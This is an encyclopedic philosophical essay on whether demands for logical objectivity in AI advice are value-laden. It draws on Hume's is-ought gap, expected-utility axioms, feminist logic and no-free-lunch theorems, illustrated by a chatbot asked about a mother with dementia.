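# Whether logical objectivity in AI systems is a value-laden choice

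## What it means to ask for logical objectivity in AI

In discussions of artificial intelligence, logical objectivity means basing answers only on facts and valid reasoning, not on emotion, personal loyalty or cultural preference. Private users ask chatbots for it, firms look for it in software that ranks job applicants, and some governments now require it in the AI systems they buy. Philosophers disagree about whether any system could achieve it, and about whether wanting it already expresses values. A judgment or method is objective here if the judge's own wishes, standpoint or interests do not distort it. A judgment is value-laden if it rests on a view about what is good, important or acceptable, and it can be value-laden without being biased, arbitrary or false.

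A request for logical objectivity can combine several wishes, and an AI system could satisfy some and fail the rest because "objective" means something different in each. In a hypothetical case, a man whose mother has dementia and lives with him asks a chatbot whether he should move her into a care home. He asks for a purely logical answer, without sympathy or any mention of what his relatives expect or what a good son does. He wants correct information about costs, falls and the likely course of the illness. He wants an adviser with no stake in the matter, unlike his sister, who stands to inherit the house, and assurance that another man with the same facts would get the same answer. He may also hope for a verdict that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, so that he can put it before the family and end the argument.

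### Four senses of objectivity

The simplest sense of objectivity is truth to the facts. *Values and Objectivity*, Koskinen's survey of the philosophical debate, describes this as the idea that an objective representation shows the world as it is, undistorted by the person who made it. If the chatbot correctly states what a care home charges per year, the figure is objective. The character of the source doesn't matter, since a partisan can state a true figure.

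Absence of personal bias is a property of the judge, so a referee who has bet on the match lacks it even if all his calls are right. People probably turn to a machine most often for this reason, because a chatbot has no money at stake. But the company that sells the chatbot has an interest in keeping its customers, and the people whose writing and opinions shaped the system had their own interests and loyalties.

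Objectivity can mean following a fixed procedure, in which the same steps apply to every case, whoever carries them out. Exam markers with an answer key come close to this. A fixed procedure can still be a bad one, such as a rule that sends everyone over eighty to a care home. Chatbots do not have even this kind of objectivity by default. Rehak (2025) points out in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a critique of common beliefs about AI, that developers deliberately build random variation into programs such as ChatGPT, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

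The most demanding sense is detachment from any standpoint, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel named the "view from nowhere" in 1986. Koskinen illustrates it with the height of a tree, which is the same from every direction. The idea fits the man's question less well, because he is asking what he should do for his own mother, and the relationship he wants the chatbot to ignore may bear on the answer. Few philosophers of science now defend knowledge without a perspective, even for science. The usual objection is that people can read evidence only through some framework of assumptions, which is compatible with the tree having a definite height.

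People also call a result objective when several independent methods confirm it, or when everyone competent agrees on it, and the philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that these uses share no single meaning. Koskinen finds some unity in the word's purpose. On this proposal, to call something objective is to claim that it is safe to rely on because someone has dealt with an important risk that comes from human failings as knowers. Ian Hacking, less charitably, thought that "objective" mostly serves to put a statement beyond criticism and adds nothing to its content. Both descriptions fit the man with the chatbot, who wants advice that he can rely on and that his sister cannot contest. Koskinen's proposal is more useful for AI because it replaces a vague compliment with an answerable question about which failing the designers guarded against and how. A fixed procedure, for example, guards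 against favouritism but not against a false premise.

### The value-free ideal

Many people who ask for objectivity mean freedom from values, but philosophers distinguish two kinds of values. An epistemic value is a quality people prize because they think it leads to truth, such as accuracy, consistency, simplicity or predictive power. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, pointed out in 1977 that scientists have to weigh these against each other, since the most accurate theory is not always the simplest. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or personal, such as fairness, loyalty or a person's comfort.

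The value-free ideal is the view that only epistemic values should influence the step from evidence to conclusion. Max Weber, an early advocate, accepted in 1904 that values guide the choice of questions and asked only that the research itself be free of them. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, writes that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments as much as possible when they make genuinely scientific choices. Under this rule, a researcher may study a cancer because her brother died of it, and a health ministry may use her findings according to its politics, but her grief should not influence her conclusion about whether a drug works.

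Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus against the ideal among philosophers who work on science and values, although new defences appear regularly. These philosophers have a professional interest in values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their arguments, and those arguments do not apply equally to all research. Koskinen concedes that political values are hard to find in most of mathematics, and that the objections have most force in research that informs decisions.

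The man also asks for more than the ideal covers. He wants logic to settle the decision itself, but the ideal applies only to conclusions about matters of fact. Someone who followed it strictly could have a chatbot estimate the risk of a fall at home and in care, on epistemic grounds only, and would then leave the decision to him.

### Calculation and judgment

The hope of settling disputes by calculation is older than computers. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, planned a symbolic language exact enough for two people to calculate which of them was right. As Louis Couturat explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), the language went together with an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, which was to begin by defining the simplest terms, so the two people would have needed common definitions before they could calculate anything.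 Three centuries later, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the same hope. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he separated deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. According to a summary of the book from Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council, this judgment can include emotion. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's concession that computers might reach correct decisions in courtrooms and psychiatric clinics, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

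Weizenbaum's objection is therefore moral, and better machines do not refute it. A defender of calculation can still reasonably reply that when a computed policy turns out badly, the fault often lies in the assumptions someone fed into it. A calculation that left out grief or fear can be run again with both included. The disagreement is then about the assumptions and who supplies them.

### How a language model is made

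The chatbot in the example runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, then adjust it through further training and instructions, and people make choices at each step.

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text. They then tune the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. In use, as Rehak describes, the model calculates a likely next word, adds it to the input, and repeats until the answer is complete. The choices developers make during this training are which languages and sources to include and what to filter out.

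A model at this stage can continue a text but gives poor advice, so developers train it further on ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, or a second model compares them using written criteria. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Someone has to pick the raters and tell them what "better" means. If the raters prefer a brisk answer about dementia to a gentle one, the model will tend to be brisk.

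Some developers write principles for the model's conduct and use them in training. The company that offers a chatbot usually also puts instructions, which the user doesn't see, before each conversation. The man's request for pure logic comes after all this, as a few more words of input. It can change the answer a good deal, but not which texts the developers selected or what the raters liked.

Rehak concludes that because models generate text word by word, truth is not a criterion for their output and cannot easily become one. This is too strong for current systems, because developers also reward models for correct mathematical answers and computer code that a program can check. But the care-home question has no answer key, so somebody's preference has to serve as the standard.

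### Three claims that people run together

The statement that logical objectivity is a value-laden choice can mean any of the following:

- Objective reasoning needs value premises: logic and data cannot yield a recommendation until someone adds a view about what matters.
- The decision to pursue objectivity is itself a value choice.
- The pursuit of objectivity conflicts with what people feel and with what their cultures prize.

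These claims need different kinds of support. Defending the claim about premises requires analyzing how arguments and inferences work. Defending the claim about the decision requires examining why people want an objective system. The claim about conflict is largely an empirical matter for psychologists and anthropologists.

An AI's answer can rest on a value premise, conflict with someone's feelings or customs, or come from a system whose designers had moral motives, and any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother's wish to stay at home outweighs everything except her safety. The chatbot's reasoning then has a value premise, but it doesn't conflict with his feelings because the premise is his own. A doctor's accurate prognosis may need no moral premise and still offend a family whose custom is to keep such news from the patient. A factory may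 make thermometers out of concern for sick children, but that concern doesn't make a reading of 39 degrees a matter of values. Critics of objective AI sometimes mistakenly infer from the designers' motives that every answer is merely the designers' opinion, while its admirers mistakenly infer from the neutrality of the arithmetic that the whole recommendation is neutral.

### Values as causes and values as reasons

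The claim about the decision to pursue objectivity is the easiest of the three to make true, and in one sense it is trivial. Zina Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguished four ways a value can bear on a choice, and developed them in a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* Two of them are causal. First, someone's values can influence a choice, even one made by a person who does not share them. In 2015, for example, the US National Institutes of Health, out of concern for equality, encouraged researchers to separate their data by sex, and scientists who never considered equality have analysed their data differently since. Second, a choice can affect something that people value, as when a detail in a storm model changes which towns evacuate.

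The remaining two treat values as reasons. A motivating reason is one that actually moves a person to act, while a justifying reason counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anybody. A single decision can have different motivating and justifying reasons. For example, a company might train its model to give detached answers because business customers pay for them, and defend the policy by arguing that detached answers mislead fewer people.

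Every AI system is value-laden in the causal sense. While examining the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's argument that learning algorithms cannot be free of values even in principle, Sterkenburg explains why in *Values in Machine Learning*. People start machine-learning projects for practical ends, and all later design choices follow from that, so values are part of the causal history of every algorithm in use. The same is true of a chatbot designed to console people and of a thermometer. Because all designs share this property, it gives no reason to prefer or distrust any of them. Motives are not much more help, since they are facts about the developers and may differ from one engineer to the next.

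The claim that logical objectivity is a value-laden choice becomes informative when it is about justification. Anyone who makes it must then name the value that favours an objective system over a particular rival, so that a person who ranked values differently would have a reason to choose the rival. Someone who values equal treatment might prefer a system that gives the same advice to every family with the same facts, while someone who cares more about attention to the individual would want a system that asks about the mother's life first. In some fields the justification is openly moral. Koskinen observes that people demand objectivity of judges, officials and journalists as a duty to set their own values aside. Defenders of objectivity can accept this, because they can say that a litigant is owed an impartial judge and that the value in question is a good one.

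It remains open whether a value that justifies choosing a method also makes the method's results value-laden. Ward examines this question through a debate about coin flips. Some philosophers argue that when the evidence leaves a scientist's choice open, non-epistemic values must settle it. Opponents answer that the scientist could flip a coin. P. D. Magnus replies that flipping a coin is a practical decision too. A man who tosses one to pick a restaurant does so because he wants lunch and does not want to spend the afternoon deliberating. Ward argues that whether the coin keeps values out depends on what "value-laden" means. If it means that the choice affects people's lives, the choice is value-laden however the coin lands. If it means that values moved the scientist to pick one option over the other, the coin does keep values out. If it means that values justify the choice, Ward holds that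 someone still has to show that a value that justifies the procedure also justifies each result.

Anyone who draws conclusions about an adviser's advice from the choice to use a logical adviser faces the same gap. To close it, they have to show where in the process a different value would have changed the answer. Parts of the man's question have no such point, because the care-home bill comes to the same total whatever his reasons for asking. But he also told the chatbot to leave feelings out, and if that instruction excludes his mother's distress as well as his own, the recommendation may well be reversed.

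## What logic can settle and what it must be given

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Suppose the chatbot tells the man that everyone with dementia who lives at home falls within a year, that his mother has dementia and lives at home, and that she will therefore fall within a year. This argument is valid but still bad, because its first premise is false. Validity guarantees only that no error enters between the premises and the conclusion. It depends on the argument's form, not its subject, so the argument would still be valid if "asthma" replaced "dementia".

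Suppose the chatbot argues that his mother is less likely to fall in a care home, so she ought to move there. This argument is invalid because his sister could accept the premise but reject the conclusion on the grounds that their mother would be miserable there. The argument becomes valid if the chatbot adds the premise that a person ought to live wherever she is least likely to fall, but that premise is a judgment about what matters, which records of falls don't contain.

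### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume made the best-known statement of this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that writers on morality move without notice from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, and never explain how the second kind could follow from the first. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads this as a point about deduction in general, that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything missing from its premises. "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X" without the further moral premise that people ought to do what God commands, even if a believer finds that premise obvious.

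Hume probably had in mind the logic of his day, which dealt mainly with syllogisms, such as "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". No term can appear in the conclusion of a valid syllogism unless it appears in a premise, so premises without an "ought" cannot yield a conclusion with one. Modern logic recognises many more kinds of argument. The logician Prior defended Hume's principle in *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* (1949) but published counterexamples to it in 1960.

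The most famous example starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is strange but valid, because an either-or statement is true if at least one of its parts is true.

If the either-or statement is a moral one, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a fact about tea-drinking. If it is not, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together they entail the clearly moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The added premise is false, but that doesn't affect the argument's validity. Either way, a valid argument seems to derive an "ought" from an "is".

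Pigden replies by swapping the moral words for others. If "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot", the first inference is still valid. Tea-drinking is common in England, so either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. But nobody would say that Prior had deduced a fact about hedgehogs from a fact about tea. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in a conclusion if replacing it throughout with any other expression of the same grammatical type would leave the inference valid. He restates Hume's principle as the claim that premises without moral expressions never entail a conclusion in which the moral expressions are non-vacuous. The other half of the dilemma is consistent with this principle, because the "ought" in "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is not vacuous there, but the either-or premise already contained it.

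Another of Prior's examples is more relevant to advice. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Pigden counts the moral words here as vacuous too, since the argument would be equally valid with "are hedgehogs" in place of "ought to be reverent", and it gives no undertaker an actual duty. But a chatbot can use the same form. From the fact that the care home is the safest option, it can validly conclude that if the man ought to choose the safest option, he ought to choose the care home. That may be as close as an adviser can get to a recommendation from facts alone, and it leaves him to decide whether he ought to choose the safest option.

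Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, derives a version of the is-ought gap from a general theorem about barriers that valid arguments cannot cross. Some of the other barriers are less controversial, such as the one that prevents any number of statements about particular swans from entailing that all swans are white. In an earlier version, which she developed with Greg Restall, a true descriptive sentence stays true if the norms change and all other facts stay the same, whereas some change of norms would make a true normative sentence false. So in any possible case where an argument's descriptive premises and normative conclusion are all true, some change of norms would make the conclusion false and leave the premises true. The argument therefore has a counterexample and is invalid.

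On this test, Prior's either-or sentence is neither descriptive nor normative. A change of norms can make the sentence false where tea-drinking is rare, but not where it is common. The dilemma fails because it assumes that every sentence is one or the other.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, still considers Hume's principle false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Standard logics of obligation contain this inference, but nobody could fail to meet such an obligation, so it gives no guidance.

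Pigden argues that a definition linking facts to a moral conclusion is itself a moral premise. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, an article for general readers, distinguishes what follows by logic alone from what follows by logic together with the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor" yields "Fritz is unmarried" only with the help of a definition. Similarly, a developer could define "the right choice" as "the choice with the fewest falls" and let a program deduce the right choice from hospital statistics. Writing this moral premise into the software's vocabulary would only make it harder for users to notice.

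### What follows and what to believe

Someone who believes the premises of a valid argument may still have good reason not to believe its conclusion. Gilbert Harman argued in 1984 that principles of logic are not rules for changing one's beliefs. Kimiagari (2025), in *Feminist Values and Plumwood's Account of Logic*, quotes his example of a person who believes P and also believes that if P then Q. If both beliefs are true, Q must be true. But Q may be absurd, and then the sensible course is to give up one of the beliefs. Even when Q is acceptable, there may be no point in adding it, because any set of beliefs has endless trivial consequences and a mind is finite.

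Suppose the man believes that his mother should live wherever she is safest. The chatbot then establishes that she would be safest in a locked ward where the nurses rarely let her out of bed. Together, the two statements entail that she should live there. He can accept this or decide that safety is not the only thing that matters after all. Both responses are consistent, and no rule of logic favours either. A relative who calls him illogical for rejecting the conclusion is mistaken, since he has used a valid argument to find out that he didn't believe one of its premises.

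Kimiagari objects that logic is still closely connected with belief, because people who argue carefully, as in court, rely on its laws. Harman can agree. A barrister who shows that a witness's two statements contradict each other has proved that at least one is false, but needs other evidence to show which. Similarly, a program that finds contradictions in a user's opinions can be very useful, but someone must still judge which opinion to drop.

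### Consistent preferences

Economists and AI researchers have a more exact standard of rational choice, which might seem to go further than logic. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. It applies to preferences among options, including gambles with known probabilities. Modern textbooks usually give four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
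- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still prefers A when each comes with the same chance of getting some third outcome instead.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

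The man could apply this to his mother. He gives a utility of 1 to her living safely at home and 0 to her breaking a hip there. To find the care home's utility, he asks what chance of safety at home, with a broken hip as the alternative, would be exactly as good as the care home for certain. If his answer is 70 per cent, the care home has a utility of 0.7. If the real risk of a broken hip at home is 20 per cent, staying there has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so he should keep her there. His sister accepts the same risk estimate, and she too can satisfy every axiom, but she answers 90 per cent, so for her the care home has a utility of 0.9 and their mother should move.

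A man who hated his mother and ranked her broken hip highest could also satisfy the axioms. They rule out certain patterns of preference, whatever the person wants. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money, which would be foolish whatever A, B and C were. The axioms are compatible with Hume's view that people's ends come from their passions, but they don't prove it.

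The axioms still exclude some moral outlooks. A person who believes that no gain in comfort could justify even the smallest extra risk of death violates continuity. Someone who finds it impossible to compare her mother's safety with her mother's freedom violates completeness. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence but seem reasonable to many people. A developer who builds an AI system to satisfy all four axioms therefore takes a position against these people, although the system could still have almost any goal.

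### Lives and life-years

Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two treatments. Option A saves five people, who will each live two more years. Option B saves two people, who will each live ten more years. Two computer programs can choose differently without either making an error in logic, if one is told to save as many lives as possible and the other to save as many years of life as possible. The first picks A, and the second picks B, which saves twenty years of life to A's ten.

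Both programs are also objective in several ordinary senses. They use correct figures, have no stake in who survives, and apply one rule to every patient. Each satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if it maximises the expected number of lives or years saved. An auditor checking for false data, favouritism and inconsistency would pass both, even though they give opposite recommendations.

The hospital might compromise by scoring one point for each life saved and *w* points for each year gained. Option A then scores 5 + 10*w* and option B scores 2 + 20*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.3, with A winning below that and B above it. A computer can find this threshold, so the staff can see exactly what they disagree about, but it cannot find the correct value of *w* in the patients' records.

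More facts can sometimes end the dispute. If the doctors discovered that the five people in option A would live five more years each, A would save more lives and more years, and both programs would choose it. With the original figures, the staff have to argue about values. Someone who counts lives can say that each patient has an equal claim to rescue, and that counting years puts old and chronically ill people at a disadvantage. Someone who counts years can reply that patients want rescue for the time it gives them, and that almost anyone would choose ten years over two for themselves. A person might change sides on hearing these reasons.

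### Whether reason can supply the values

Many people conclude from such cases that the choice of values is subjective. Moral realists disagree because they believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree because they believe that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to certain values. If either group is right, reason can establish ends as well as the means to them.

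The philosopher Derek Parfit, a realist, imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or pain, and his preferences can satisfy all the axioms. Parfit still considered him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. A follower of Hume can answer that the preference is bizarre but not irrational. That answer is consistent, but it means that nobody could fault the man's reasoning, even once he is in agony.

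Thomas Nagel, who coined the phrase "view from nowhere", argued that severe pain gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so, not only the person in pain. He held that people who look at the pain impersonally still see that it is bad. On this account, detachment removes favouritism but not values. An adviser who took the most detached view possible would therefore count the mother's distress, because it gives a reason to act no matter who feels it.

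Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, tried in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) to derive moral obligation from what it takes to act for reasons:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in roles and identities that they value, such as being a son or a nurse.
3. They need such identities only because they are human beings who act for reasons, so in valuing any of them they must value their own humanity.
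4. Reasons are public, in the sense that people can share them, so they must value the humanity of others too.

Critics usually attack the last step. A selfish person can apparently value his own capacity to choose without valuing anyone else's, even if he understands that others value theirs. David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. Even if agency commits people to certain values, someone could ask why she should care about being an agent rather than something very similar without those commitments. Korsgaard's defenders reply that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent.

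In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles, one resembling an ethics of duties and the other an ethics of consequences, and holds that people must weigh them against each other. So even with a successful derivation, the hospital might still have to judge whether to save more lives or more years of life.

These philosophers can all accept the gap between "is" and "ought", because it concerns what follows from non-moral premises and they claim that reason gives access to moral ones. Pigden points out that Ralph Cudworth, perhaps the first to notice the gap, was a seventeenth-century rationalist, and that Thomas Reid, who also believed in moral facts, readily accepted Hume's remark. Pigden later argued in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010) that nothing about the nature of morality follows from the defensible version of the principle. It does not refute the view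 that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, or support the view that moral statements only express attitudes. According to *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics*, the question that matters to philosophers of ethics is whether non-moral facts alone fully account for moral ones, which is a metaphysical question and not a logical one.

A premise can be both value-laden and objective. If severe pain really gives everyone a reason to relieve it, an AI system that reasons from that premise relies on a value that does not reflect anyone's wishes or interests. Philosophers have not agreed on a method for telling which premises are both.

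### Why relativism does not follow

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or culture. It does not follow from the fact that all advice rests on values and that values differ, though people often infer it from this. In Pigden's example, a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs also needs a premise about hedgehogs, but nobody infers that the truth about hedgehogs varies between cultures. A relativist needs the further claim that no value premise is correct except by someone's standards. The usual argument for that claim is that moral disagreement persists among informed people. The argument is serious, but it is separate from the point about premises, and people have also disagreed for centuries about matters of fact.

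Values can also respond to evidence. In *From Anti-Exceptionalism to Feminist Logic* (2024), Russell reports the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of committed communists in Eastern Europe who lost their faith after living under communism. Experience taught them that they had been wrong about what was good. The man might learn something similar if he put safety above everything and then visited his mother in the locked ward. Anderson is mainly arguing against dogmatism, the use of values to fix a conclusion whatever the evidence. A sceptic can still deny that disappointment is evidence about value, but would then have to explain why people so often treat it as a discovery.

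A developer could not get neutral instructions from relativism either. Families in different cultures disagree about whether a parent with dementia should live with her children, but concluding from this that a chatbot ought to defer to each user's culture requires a value premise. A mother and son may also disagree about what their culture requires.

### Whether the choice of logic carries values

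All these examples have taken the rules of inference for granted and found values only in the premises. Some philosophers argue that the rules carry values too. Logicians have developed many systems of logic, and these disagree about which arguments are valid. In classical logic, the system in most textbooks, a contradiction entails every statement whatever. The derivation takes four lines:

1. P. (Premise.)
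2. Not P. (Premise.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1, since an either-or statement is true if one of its parts is.)
4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out P.)

Logicians call this result explosion. If one hospital record lists the mother as allergic to penicillin and another lists her as not allergic, classical logic implies that the moon is made of green cheese. As in Prior's dilemma, the first step uses "or" to join an arbitrary claim to the original one, and the second rules out the original.

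Relevance logics block the derivation by requiring a connection between the premises and the conclusion. Kimiagari describes a version in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. Suppose P is both true and false, and Q is just false. Then lines 1 and 2 are true, and line 3 is true because P is, but line 4 is false, so the last step is not valid. Giving up that step is a drawback, because people use it all the time. For example, if they know the keys are in the coat or the bag, and the keys are not in the coat, they conclude that the keys are in the bag.

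Engineers have a practical reason to consider relevance logic, since large databases contain contradictions. Val Plumwood, an Australian philosopher who helped develop it, gave a political reason in 1993. She distinguished a dichotomy, which is any division into two, from a dualism, which ranks one side above the other, as with master and slave. *(What) is feminist logic?* (Saint-Croix and Cook, 2024) explains the five marks of a dualism that she listed. People treat the lower side as mere background, exaggerate its difference from the upper side, define it by its relation to the upper side, value it only as a means, and regard its members as all alike.

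Plumwood found such marks in classical negation. In classical logic, not-P has no content of its own, because it covers whatever P leaves out. Explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every statement, keeps P and not-P as far apart as possible. She concluded that logicians had favoured classical logic over its rivals partly because its structure suited a culture of domination, and that relevance logic could express difference without hierarchy. Some of her colleagues had similar politics. Eckert and Donahue's *Towards a feminist logic* places her in a group of logicians in Canberra, two of whom attacked "the ideology of consistency".

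Interpreters disagree about how much of classical logic Plumwood meant to reject. Saint-Croix and Cook take her argument to count against the law of excluded middle, the principle that either P or not-P is true. Ferguson (2023), in *From Excluded Middle to Homogenization in Plumwood's Feminist Critique of Logic*, holds that she considered the law compatible with her aims, even though the negation she recommended violates it. He also asks whether a logic that merely tolerates contradictions would serve her purposes. If it would, her argument supports a large family of logics rather than relevance logic in particular.

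Saint-Croix and Cook think the main purpose of logic is to guide inquiry by setting rules for what people may accept or reject. Good rules of inquiry often vary with people's situation and purposes, and Saint-Croix and Cook see no reason why the rules of logic should be different. An obvious objection is that logic is independent of politics, because whether Q follows from P depends on the form and meaning of the two statements, not on who is asking. They answer that this is persuasive only if the main purpose of logic is to map relations between statements. They claim only that feminist work may provide evidence about which logic is best for everyone, not that women should have a logic of their own.

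Harman's distinction weakens this answer. If logical principles are not rules for belief, a political argument about how people should reason does not settle what follows from what. Saint-Croix and Cook have shown that values can bear on which logic we choose as a guide to reasoning, but the objection still applies to a political test of validity itself.

Andrea Nye argued in 1990 that logic is thoroughly political, a tool of male power that feminists should abandon. Saint-Croix and Cook reply that she confuses how people have used logic with how they could use it. The logician Susan Stebbing had already given a good example of how feminists could use it in 1939. Bertrand Russell had claimed that when a well-dressed woman walks through an Underground carriage, every other woman glares at her, except perhaps those who are even better dressed. Stebbing pointed out that this generalization didn't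 follow from anything he could have observed, and she needed no new logic to do it.

Gillian Russell agrees with Plumwood that people treat male and female as a dualism, but denies that classical negation is responsible. Odd whole numbers are those that are not even, but this doesn't make them inferior to even ones. We could also define the odd numbers first and call the rest "not odd". MacPherson similarly argues in *Three Misrepresentations of Logic* that either side can come first, because the negation of not-P is P again, whereas a master and a slave cannot trade places so easily. Russell adds that the meaning of not-P also depends on the meaning of P in relevance logic, so this dependence can't be a reason to prefer relevance logic to classical logic.

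Kimiagari considers the example of odd and even numbers unfair, because Plumwood meant only that some uses of negation in ordinary language create dualisms. Restović (2023), in *Feminist Logic, Literally*, similarly argues that classical logic is oppressive only when people apply it to concepts that already involve a hierarchy or could easily acquire one. This makes Plumwood's view easier to believe, but it is also a large concession to Russell. If negating "male" does harm but negating "even" does not, the harm comes mostly from the concept of "male" and the society that ranks people by it.

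Russell accepts that values could influence the choice of logic in other ways. She considers the view that logicians choose between systems as scientists choose between theories, by asking which one explains the evidence best. Such human judgments leave room for bias, including gender bias, although she doubts there has been much of it, since logicians do not seem to associate some logics with men and others with women. Values can also legitimately decide which logics people develop, such as a logic of social hierarchies. But she rules out using values to determine the result, for example by rejecting a form of proof as anti-feminist without asking whether it leads from truths to falsehoods.

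Psychologists can study whether people in some cultures tolerate contradiction more readily than others, but their findings would not affect whether the four-line derivation is valid. A hospital might adopt relevance logic for its records because its managers don't want a clerical contradiction to endanger patients. Their reason would be moral, but anyone could check whether a conclusion followed from the records under the chosen rules.

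## Why data alone do not fix a conclusion

The man also asks the chatbot to predict whether his mother will fall if she stays at home. This question contains no "ought", but hospital records alone can't answer it. She isn't in the records, so any answer has to go beyond them. Philosophers call this kind of inference induction. Unlike a valid argument, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

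Suppose the chatbot has records of four people with dementia who lived at home.

| Patient | Age | Daily medicines | Fell within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 2 | No |
| B | 75 | 3 | No |
| C | 86 | 7 | Yes |
| D | 90 | 8 | Yes |

The rule that people over 80 fall fits the records of all four patients, and so does the rule that people who take more than five medicines fall. The mother is 84 and takes two medicines, so the age rule predicts that she will fall and the medicine rule predicts that she will not. This is an example of underdetermination, which means that a finite body of data is compatible with more than one conclusion.

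More data eliminate some rules, but they never leave only one. A fifth patient, aged 85 and on two medicines, who did not fall would refute the age rule. The rule that people over 80 fall unless they are exactly 85 would survive. People would reject that rule because they don't believe that being exactly 85 prevents falls. That judgment is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about human bodies, not from the five records.

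Hume asked what could justify any step from past cases to new ones. Someone who answers that nature has been uniform so far is using induction to defend induction. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that the uniformity of nature would be little help even if granted, because things can resemble each other in endless ways. Both rules rely on the mother being like earlier patients, but one compares her with patients of her age and the other with patients who had as few prescriptions.

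### No free lunch

Computer scientists have proved mathematical versions of this point, called no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems concern learning algorithms, which take in data and produce a rule for predicting new cases. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning algorithms predict equally well on average, if every possible set of outcomes for the new cases counts equally. With three new patients, for example, there are eight possible patterns of falls. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it will be right about all three patients in one pattern, two patients in three patterns, one patient in three patterns and no patients in one pattern. The average is 1.5 out of three, no better than tossing a coin.

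Sterkenburg objects that counting every pattern equally is itself a strong assumption. It means assuming that falls have no connection with age, medicines or anything else, in which case nobody could learn to predict them. Other versions of the theorem avoid this assumption and prove the weaker result that, for every learning algorithm, there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. So no algorithm is reliable in every situation, and each depends on built-in assumptions that fit only some situations. Researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias, without implying any prejudice.

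The theorem does not imply that the two rules are equally good bets in the actual world, or that a hospital would do just as well by tossing a coin. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has argued that moral or political values must decide what the data leave open, but this does not follow directly from the theorem. Critics of value-free science often take their examples from fields with obvious political implications, so their opponents can reply that more theoretical fields are different. In the conference paper *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan saw the theorem as a way to avoid this reply, because it covers all inductive reasoning.

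As Sterkenburg summarises her later version, accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses until someone adds assumptions. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy, so non-epistemic values are the natural thing to add. He considers this inference too quick, since designers can add assumptions about the subject simply because they believe them. A doctor who favours the medicine rule because she believes sedatives make people dizzy has added a belief about sedatives, not a view about how people should live. She may be wrong, but she is trying to predict accurately.

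### Johnson's argument

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sets aside prejudiced data and engineers under commercial pressure. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not build a value-free learning algorithm that works on real data and affects real people.

She begins with the popular picture of a program that considers just the facts. The philosopher Louise Antony named this ideal "Dragnet objectivity", after a 1950s television series whose detective asked witnesses for just the facts. The ideal fails because someone who considered only the facts in the four patients' records could not predict anything about a fifth patient.

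Every learner needs assumptions that the evidence does not supply. Johnson calls these assumptions canons of inference. They include the shortcuts people use in seeing and thinking, and the settings of a machine-learning program. Since no canon suits every problem, she concludes that there can be no algorithm for building algorithms.

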